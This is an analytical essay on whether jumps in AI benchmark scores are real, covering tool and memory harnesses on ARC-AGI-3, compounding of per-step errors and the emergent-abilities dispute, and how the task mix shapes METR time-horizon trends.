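Grace's guess fits the AI Impacts collection, where jumps were concentrated in product features such as ship size. Trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics, such as books produced per century. For large discontinuities alone, the averages were 2.0 and 0.3.

But AI Impacts was looking for likely jumps and chose metrics to fit the inventions it had in mind, which could easily distort this comparison. People readily think of giant ships and towers, and size is the obvious thing to measure about them. Product features may therefore have more jumps partly because AI Impacts included them for their jumps.

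Some of the trends also overlap. Four of them are records for the height of structures, with five to eight discontinuities each, and the same tower often counts in several. Without those four, the product features would still average between 3.4 and 4.4 discontinuities, so double counting explains little of the gap. The effect of choosing trends that seemed likely to contain jumps is much harder to estimate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examines 50 technologies chosen roughly at random and estimates that 8 to 24 percent had a big discontinuity. In the AI Impacts collection, 32 percent of trends have one that is both large and robust. The definitions differ, but the higher figure is consistent with selection.

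The conditions for entering a category may account for several of the biggest jumps. Of the ten events that AI Impacts classed as large and robust, four came from the three records it tracked for speed across the Atlantic.

### Tools and memory as entry conditions in AI

A language model that can only write text can't open a file or run a test, so it will score zero on fixing bugs in a repository, however well it reasons about code. If its developer then teaches it to use tools, years of progress in reasoning can show up in its "agentic" score all at once.

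Real cases are usually less clear-cut. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from general text, had improved tool use and multi-step tasks in its V3.1 model of August 2025. CometAPI's *What is DeepSeek V3.1* reproduces the company's figures. On Terminal-Bench, where a model works by typing commands, V3.1 scored 31.3, compared with 5.7 for the earlier reasoning model R1-0528. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it scored 66.0, up from 44.6. But on several tests of mathematics, science and programming without tools, V3.1 only matched R1-0528, while using 25 to 50 percent fewer tokens (pieces of text), according to Willison's *DeepSeek 3.1*. The older model could already do some agentic work, so the training improved an existing ability rather than creating a new one.

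A more dramatic case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games published by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026. The foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are static puzzles in which a model works out how one coloured grid turns into another. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must explore a game, discover its rules and goal, and win in few moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the new abilities this requires. The table gives scores in percent.

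| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | – | – |
| 2024 | 53.5 | – | – |
| 2025 | – | 24 | – |
| March 2026 | – | – | 0.5 |
| July 2026 | 97.5 | 88.3 | 30.2 |

The table doesn't give a clean trend, because its first three rows are contest results and its last two are for commercial models. Still, it shows that static reasoning had improved for years before the games existed, yet the best models started near zero on the games. Scores then rose very fast. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best official score was still only 1.5 percent on June 30. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had raised it to 30.2 percent by July 24. GPT-6 Astra later reached 62.7 percent. The scoring rule exaggerates the rise somewhat because it squares a model's efficiency, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets only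 a quarter of the credit.

Part of the obstacle was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes, and it lost the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products that keep the reasoning and summarize long conversations. The same model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

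### Removing the entry condition

One way to test a claimed jump is to drop the entry condition, or help every system meet it, and see whether the jump remains. The jump for the 1919 flight disappears when we look at airspeed without requiring an ocean crossing. The first nuclear weapons have no obvious condition to drop, and their jump in power per kilogram remains.

For ARC-AGI-3, the check means giving older and newer models the same kind of help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with and without retained reasoning. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and in their own harness, also called Schema, where a model writes its theory of the game as a program, checks the program against past moves and uses it to plan.

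| Help available | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own notes | 7.8 | 62.7 |
| Retained reasoning | 38.3 (public games) | 98.6 |
| Codex | 62.3 (public games) | – |
| Schema | 96.7 (public games) | – |

Astra outscores Sol by about 60 points with retained reasoning and 55 without it, so the jump remains either way. The gap would probably be wider if Sol had faced the harder private games that Astra played. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", which seems fair on this evidence.

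When models can write and run code, there is less room for a jump. Sol scores 62.3 percent in Codex, so a perfect successor could gain only about 38 points. Claude Opus 4.8, which held the official record of 1.5 percent in June, scores 45.4 percent on the public games in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 86.1 percent in Schema. Much of the ability to learn these games must have existed before the official scores rose sharply.

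How much is hard to say, because people who have seen the public games can build their own understanding into a harness. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which researchers built harnesses around three of the games and the foundation then tried them on the full public set. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. This objection applies less to Codex and Claude Code, which are general-purpose tools, than to Schema.

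### When the boundary itself matters

A jump that disappears under this check can still have real consequences. A plane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic is useless to someone who needs to cross it, and the R-7 mattered because it could hit another continent. Similarly, a company may get little value from an AI agent until the agent can finish a whole job unattended, and that point would be hard to predict from a smooth curve of reasoning scores.

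But a technology may not become much more useful at the point where it enters a record. Planes entered the Atlantic record in 1919, yet Transport Geography's *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* dates the start of the decline of liner services to the 1950s. Ordinary travellers also needed planes to be safe, comfortable and affordable, which a speed record doesn't measure. Similarly, the telegraph cable of 1858 failed after about six weeks, and there was no permanent one until 1866.

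ARC-AGI-3 has prompted a similar disagreement. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that real-world tasks make the same demands on agents as its games do, and the foundation thinks a truly general AI shouldn't need special help with them. But Sol already retained its reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official score of 7.8 percent was a poor measure of what the model could do for people using it there. The official harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

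The line between a model and its harness also moves. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3 and that OpenAI later built it into o1. A record that covers only unaided models can therefore jump when a developer builds in a technique that outsiders have used for years. The best results with harnesses can give early warning of such a jump, as the range of rockets could have in the early 1950s.

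## How pass-or-fail scoring turns steady gains into sudden ones

A benchmark's scoring rule can produce a sudden jump in scores even when the tasks and entry conditions stay the same for years. Many AI tasks take several steps, and the usual metric is the share of tasks a system completes correctly from start to finish. Because every step has to go right, small gains in the reliability of each step multiply into a large gain in that share.

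### Why long tasks magnify small gains

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and that one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model gets the first two right with probability $p \times p$, the first three with probability $p \times p \times p$, and the whole task with probability

$$P = p^n$$

For a task with 20 steps, this gives:

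| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a model that is already good at single steps gets slightly better at them, tests of whole tasks can show it going from usually failing to usually succeeding.

If the error rate per step, $\varepsilon = 1 - p$, is small, then

$$P \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where $n\varepsilon$ is the average number of errors per task. With an average of three errors, the model completes 5 percent of its tasks. With one error it completes 37 percent, and with a tenth of an error 90 percent. Longer tasks follow the same curve, but the model needs a lower error rate to reach the same point on it.

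The formula also limits how large a jump compounding can explain. Halving the error rate roughly takes the square root of $P$, which turns 36 percent into 60 percent. On a long task, this adds at most about 25 percentage points. For the pass rate to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the error rate has to fall about 22-fold. If the pass rate rises that much between two models released a few weeks apart, either the error rate fell extremely quickly or something besides compounding contributed to the jump.

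Steps are rarely independent in practice. A coding agent can run tests, notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts at a step, notices 80 percent of its errors and gets one more try at each of those. Its success per step rises to 97.2 percent, and it completes 57 percent of 20-step tasks instead of 12 percent. Error correction lets models complete more long tasks than $p^n$ implies. But it also means that a model that learns to correct itself can improve dramatically on long tasks even if its first attempts at each step are no better.

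The pass rate also depends on how much difficulty varies between tasks. Suppose each task has 20 steps, and a model gets every step right on half of the tasks but has only an 80 percent chance of getting each step right on the other half. Its average step score is 90 percent, and it completes about 51 percent of the tasks. Calculating the pass rate from the average step score would give about 12 percent, which is too low by a factor of four.

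### The evidence for emergent abilities

Compounding is central to a long dispute about emergent abilities, the ones that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. In 2022, Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Their examples, some of which concern techniques that help only larger models, appeared at very different sizes:

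| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out working in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Benefiting from chain-of-thought in maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully on the TruthfulQA test | Gopher | 280 billion |
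| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The last of these abilities surprised experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given only one worked example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later succeeded without the architectural changes they had suggested, mainly because it was bigger.

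Wei and colleagues recognised that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-bench tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the right answer. The loss fell even among small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for sudden gains. Many of the tasks with sudden gains were classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be right throughout. And for tasks with several steps, strict scoring didn't explain why the quality of those steps rose above chance when it did.

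### Scoring the same answers differently

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of these jumps by their choice of metric. They start from the smooth fall in loss as models grow. If the loss per token follows a power law, a model with $N$ parameters gets a single token right with probability

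$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p(N)^L, \qquad \text{wrong tokens} \approx L\,\bigl(1 - p(N)\bigr)$$

When $L$ is large, accuracy stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, while the number of wrong tokens falls gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation because errors on different tokens aren't independent.

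Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump at the largest size. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, the improvement looked smooth. However, the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, so neither metric could show how performance changed between those sizes.

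Small test sets also made gains look more sudden. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time will get about 3 percent of answers entirely right, and on a 20-question test it will score zero more often than not. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the BIG-bench tasks where others had reported emergence. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases in a hand-labelled list. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people used each metric, since the most common metrics would account for most of the jumps even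 if the choice of metric had no effect. They add that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a few apparent jumps could easily arise by chance.

In multiple-choice tasks, a jump can come from a threshold effect instead of compounding. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no points to full marks on that question. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared. But an average over many questions jumps this way only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size.

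"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses image models to show that a metric can produce a jump by itself. The researchers knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in such models. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Image classifiers showed a similar jump when they got credit only for labelling every image in a group correctly.

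The image experiments show convincingly that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show that a metric created any particular jump in language models. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, concluding that some reported abilities appear to be mirages and expressly leaving open that others may be real.

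### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is off by 7,000, but its edit distance from the correct answer is only one digit. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues used a logarithmic axis to show that accuracy rises smoothly on larger test sets. On that chart, the largest model's accuracy still goes from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent.

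One of their counterexamples, French-to-English translation, is weaker. Performance jumps even under BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit for matching words and phrases. But BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching word sequences of different lengths, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, the BLEU score falls sharply when errors become slightly more common.

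Better evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models throughout training on twelve sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. This helps explain why size alone is a poor guide to when an ability will appear. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam after training on more and better-filtered text.

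On eight of the twelve sets, performance improved from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained.

Their analysis also shows how a continuous metric can mislead. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four options. A model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. In these experiments, the score improved before the threshold but was still no better than the 0.75 from equal guessing.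 Smooth Brier curves, perhaps including LaMDA's, are therefore weaker evidence of smooth learning than they seem.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, a change of pace rather than a jump in level. They didn't try continuous scores on the word problems, so compounding could still explain the pattern there. The value of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it wouldn't carry over to other models.

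### One model or hundreds of models

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues suggest that some jumps come from looking at only one model of each size. They trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, starting each network from different random values, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The most common result jumped from low to high at a certain size, but the share of networks that succeeded mostly rose gradually.

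Suppose a successful network scores 90, a failed one scores 10, and the chance of success rises by 10 percentage points with each larger size. The expected score then rises by a steady 8 points per size. But developers of large models usually train only one of each size, so they would see a few scores of 10 and then a sudden jump to 90, perhaps with a drop back to 10 before the scores stay high.

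The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. One change was sudden even across hundreds of networks: successful networks appeared once the networks had three layers instead of two, or two attention heads per layer instead of one. Zhao and colleagues take this threshold as the minimum capacity for learning the skill, which can be well below the size at which most networks succeed.

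A similar split appeared in a real language model. Researchers reset part of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to random values 80 times, then retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10 percent, they split into two groups, and above 20 percent, all scored at about chance level or better. The split at 10 percent also showed up in the loss and was very unlikely to be noise (p < 0.001). A version with 1.5 billion parameters didn't split at that percentage.

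This experiment is more informative about answer format than about knowledge. The low-scoring copies had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so they did worse than guessing. It's also uncertain how far results from such small models apply to frontier models.

In another experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies were less than a critical share of the text, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition at that share also appeared in the loss, so pass-or-fail scoring can't have caused it.

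The largest dataset in the dispute comes from Sun and Wang (2025), who, according to Berti and colleagues, re-analysed two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Performance changed gradually with model size, although gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Performance declined on three of the harder benchmarks.

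This is good evidence that language models don't all acquire an ability at the same size. It is much weaker evidence about any single family of models. The method fits smooth curves to the data, so it would tend to blur a sudden jump. And if different families cross a threshold at different sizes, pooling them will produce a gradual curve, just as averaging over tasks does.

Researchers still disagreed in October 2026 about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell approach emergence through the study of complex systems. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, they hold that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent, and that researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour. That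 may well be right about emergence as physicists and biologists use the term, but someone judging the pace of progress still has to interpret the curve.

### What rescaling can and cannot do

A rescaling replaces every score $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is continuous and strictly increasing, so better scores stay better. If the original curve jumps from $a$ to a higher value $b$, the rescaled curve jumps from $g(a)$ to $g(b)$, which is also higher, so the break remains. A rescaling also cannot put a break into a curve that has none. Raising $p$ to the 20th power is a rescaling, so compounding never creates a break in the strict sense. A pass mark can create one, because it turns every score below the cut-off into 0 and every score above it into 1.

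Edit distance uses information about wrong answers that accuracy discards, so it is more than a rescaling of accuracy and can show improvement among models that all have zero accuracy.

With real models, people only see finite gains, and rescaling the scores can make any gain look larger or smaller compared with the others. Suppose five models come out a year apart, each with per-step accuracy 3 percentage points higher than the one before. The table assumes 20-step tasks and independent errors.

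| Release | Steps right | Tasks completed | Average steps per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 5% | 7 |
| 2 | 89% | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 92% | 19% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 95% | 36% | 20 |
| 5 | 98% | 67% | 50 |

The share of steps right rises steadily, but tasks completed and steps per error accelerate. By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity, with a straight line drawn through the first four releases, the fifth is exactly on trend for steps right, two years ahead for tasks completed, and six years ahead for steps per error. The size of the jump therefore depends on which measure someone expected to keep rising in a straight line.

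GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show a similar effect. Accuracy rose from about 1 percent at 6 billion parameters to 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the models would have got 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. Under these assumptions, progress on single digits slowed from about 19 points per doubling in model size to 13, while progress on whole answers sped up from about 6 points per doubling to 19.

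### Smoothness, predictability and usefulness

In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that work by Schaeffer and colleagues suggested the ability to add was "gradual and predictable". "Gradual" and "predictable" are separate claims, and even if both are true, users may or may not notice a sudden change.

A smooth curve can still take people by surprise. On 20-step tasks, models that get 70, 75 and 80 percent of steps right complete 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 percent of the tasks. On a test with 50 such tasks, they would probably all score zero or close to it. Nobody could predict from those scores that a model with 95 percent success per step would complete 36 percent. Someone who had measured the individual steps could, though they would still need to forecast when a model would reach 95 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or very large test sets if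 the metric has to be strict.

Sudden changes can also be predictable, as Ye and colleagues showed with emergent BIG-bench tasks.

Whether users experience a threshold depends on how useful an imperfect result is to them. A translator can correct one bad sentence in a draft, so a slightly better draft is slightly more useful, but a bank transfer to the wrong account has no partial value. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no studies measuring whether people's judgments of AI output have such thresholds.

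Even when usefulness rises smoothly, the decision to use a model can change suddenly. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, checking a model's attempt takes 15, and a failed attempt is worthless. If the model succeeds with probability $P$, using it saves an average of $60P - 15$ minutes, so it saves time only when $P$ is above one quarter. On a job with 20 steps that must all succeed, a model with 90 percent success per step wastes about 8 minutes per attempt, one with 95 percent saves about 6.5, and one with 99 percent saves about 34. A firm might therefore go from never using models for this kind of job to always using them, even though the first model worth using saves only a few minutes each time.

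### Plotting partial credit beside the pass rate

Anyone judging a claimed jump should plot partial credit beside the pass rate for the same models and outputs. For a bug fix, partial credit might be the share of relevant tests the new code passes. For a long research job, it might be the share of milestones the agent reaches.

| Partial credit | Pass rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Jumps | Compounding or a pass mark |
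| Jumps | Jumps | A new skill, the removal of an obstacle, or a large gap between the models |
| Barely changes | Jumps | Success at one last difficult step, or a change in the grading |
| Rises steadily | Stays near zero | Progress that could soon produce a jump in the pass rate |

The partial score has to measure something that matters for the task, which edit distance arguably doesn't do for arithmetic. It also has to give zero to an agent that does nothing. If 95 percent of a program's tests already pass despite the bug, counting all of them would give that agent 95 percent credit, so only the tests that the bug breaks should count. For multiple-choice questions, the chart should show the score a model would get by guessing. It's best to choose the partial score before seeing the results, since anyone who tries enough metrics will probably find one that makes the curve look smooth.

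If the tasks have a known number of steps, researchers can also use the two scores to test the compounding explanation. A model that succeeds at 95 percent of steps should complete about 36 percent of 20-step tasks. If it completes 70 percent, it is probably correcting its own mistakes, or its errors are concentrated in a few hard tasks. Researchers should be able to tell which from the records of individual attempts.

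## How the task mix changes the trend in task length

AI models fail long tasks more often than short ones, so a benchmark's pass rate depends on how many of each it contains. Instead of a pass rate, METR reports a model's 50 percent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. This puts GPT-2 and the models of 2026 on one scale, in minutes. But the estimates and the trend drawn through them still depend on which tasks METR uses.

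### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR's procedure has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less, becomes the task's length. For 29 percent of the current tasks METR has no usable times, so an expert's estimate takes their place.
2. Each model attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt passes or fails.
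3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve in step 3 has two adjustable numbers, the horizon $h$ and a slope $\beta$. METR (2026), in a note by Alexander Barry on modelling assumptions, gives a formula for the chance of success $P$ on a task of length $t$ that amounts to

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

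The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. It falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The length at which a model succeeds with any other probability $p$ is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The arithmetic is easiest when $\beta$ is 1, because the odds of success are then $h/t$. A model with a one-hour horizon has 4 to 1 odds of completing a 15-minute task, which is an 80 percent chance. The table compares this model with a successor whose horizon is twice as long.

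| Human time | 4 min | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour horizon | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Two-hour horizon | 97% | 89% | 67% | 33% | 11% |

On a test with equal numbers of 15-minute and 4-hour tasks, the first model would pass 50 percent. If three quarters of the tasks were short, it would pass 65 percent. The appeal of the horizon measure is that it would be one hour on both tests. But it stays the same only if the curve has the right shape and tasks of the same length are about equally hard whichever ones METR picks.

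At its 50 percent horizon, a model usually succeeds at some tasks and usually fails at others, rather than having an even chance at each, so the choice of tasks matters. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in 83 percent of cases a model either passed all of its attempts at a task or failed them all. METR's type of curve would have predicted about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent.

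The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time, not what someone who already knows the job could do.

### The same models on a revised set of tasks

METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks is a fairly good natural experiment. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, so the total went from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of these horizons in minutes.

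| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Lower estimates at the start and higher ones at the end make the line steeper. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the second version of GPT-4. On the old tasks, the horizon grew 16-fold between them, which is one doubling every 159 days. On the new tasks it grew 59-fold, or one doubling every 109 days. About two thirds of the extra growth comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, a model that had not changed at all. These are the two models whose estimates moved most, so the trend through all the models shifted less:

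| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals. In the first row, the new figure still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore "reflect a slightly different underlying trend". It considers the new set better but says it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. It also switched testing software at the same time, but according to its own checks, this explains only a small part of the change.

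The two intervals for models since 2023 overlap, and the new estimate of 131 days lies inside the old interval. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the new task set kept 155 of the old tasks, some in altered form. As METR points out, the intervals describe how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. With so many tasks shared, one would expect the two estimates to be closer together than if they came from independent sets.

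Some people interpreted the revision as a change in AI progress itself. *METR Time Horizons* reported that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster", but it compared the original doubling time of seven months with the trend since 2024, which changes the starting date as well as the tasks. On the old tasks, time horizons since 2024 were already doubling every 109 days, or growing about tenfold a year. Moving the starting date from 2019 to 2024 adds about 1.5 doublings a year, and changing the tasks adds another 0.8. Whether the trend actually changed in 2024 is a separate statistical question.

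### How a few tasks can make a leap

The effect is larger for individual models. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 were advancing.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The time horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 131 days, that increase should have taken about 165 days, so the model looked three months ahead of the trend.

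METR also recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose descriptions are public. Most models' horizons moved by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's stayed at about five hours, the gain equals about 69 days of progress, and Opus 4.6 was roughly on trend. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning optimisation tasks. On four of them, the pass rate rose from between 0 and 50 percent for Opus 4.5 to between 86 and 100 percent for Opus 4.6.

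These points don't show that the higher figure is wrong. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation, but its release would have looked less dramatic on a set with three optimisation tasks than on a set with ten. METR reduces this problem by giving less weight to each task in a family of similar ones (a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks), but this weighting is also a choice about the task mix.

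Easy tasks also affect the measured horizon, and doing better on them can lower it. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve has only one slope, and a few careless failures on trivial tasks make it shallower. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

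Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Cotra, who works at METR, still sharply raised an end-of-year forecast, partly because the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. That seems sensible, because the number of long tasks solved is easier to trust than the exact point where a fitted curve crosses a threshold. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

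### Where longer tasks are barely harder

METR plots horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks like as big an achievement as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it is, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let it follow a flexible curve $f$ that can never fall:

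$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's ability, and $\beta$ is the same for all models. The full version also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's collection, a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the length of task a model can do from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

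A flat stretch can turn a steady gain into a jump. In the simple version of the formula, the horizon is the length at which $f(\log_2 h) = \alpha/\beta$. A small gain in ability therefore changes it by

$$\Delta \log_2 h \approx \frac{\Delta(\alpha/\beta)}{f'(\log_2 h)}$$

where $f'$ is the steepness of the curve. The flatter the curve, the further the horizon moves.

Suppose that difficulty normally rises by one unit each time a task doubles in length, but that it rises by only one unit in total between 2 and 32 minutes. Five releases, each one unit more able than the last, would have these horizons:

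| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Horizon in minutes | 1 | 2 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

The third release multiplies the horizon by 16, while every other release doubles it, even though it improved by exactly as much as the others. Anyone who used it for ordinary work would notice something unusual only on tasks between 2 and 32 minutes long, where its success rate would rise by about the same modest amount on all of them.

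METR's published plot has no such leap, apparently because METR forces a straight line through the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability into minutes, these matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). Their own horizons matched less well, especially for models that METR puts between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. METR seems to have measured ability on these tasks quite accurately, so its smooth line may be a good description of progress even though some of the minutes on it are wrong.

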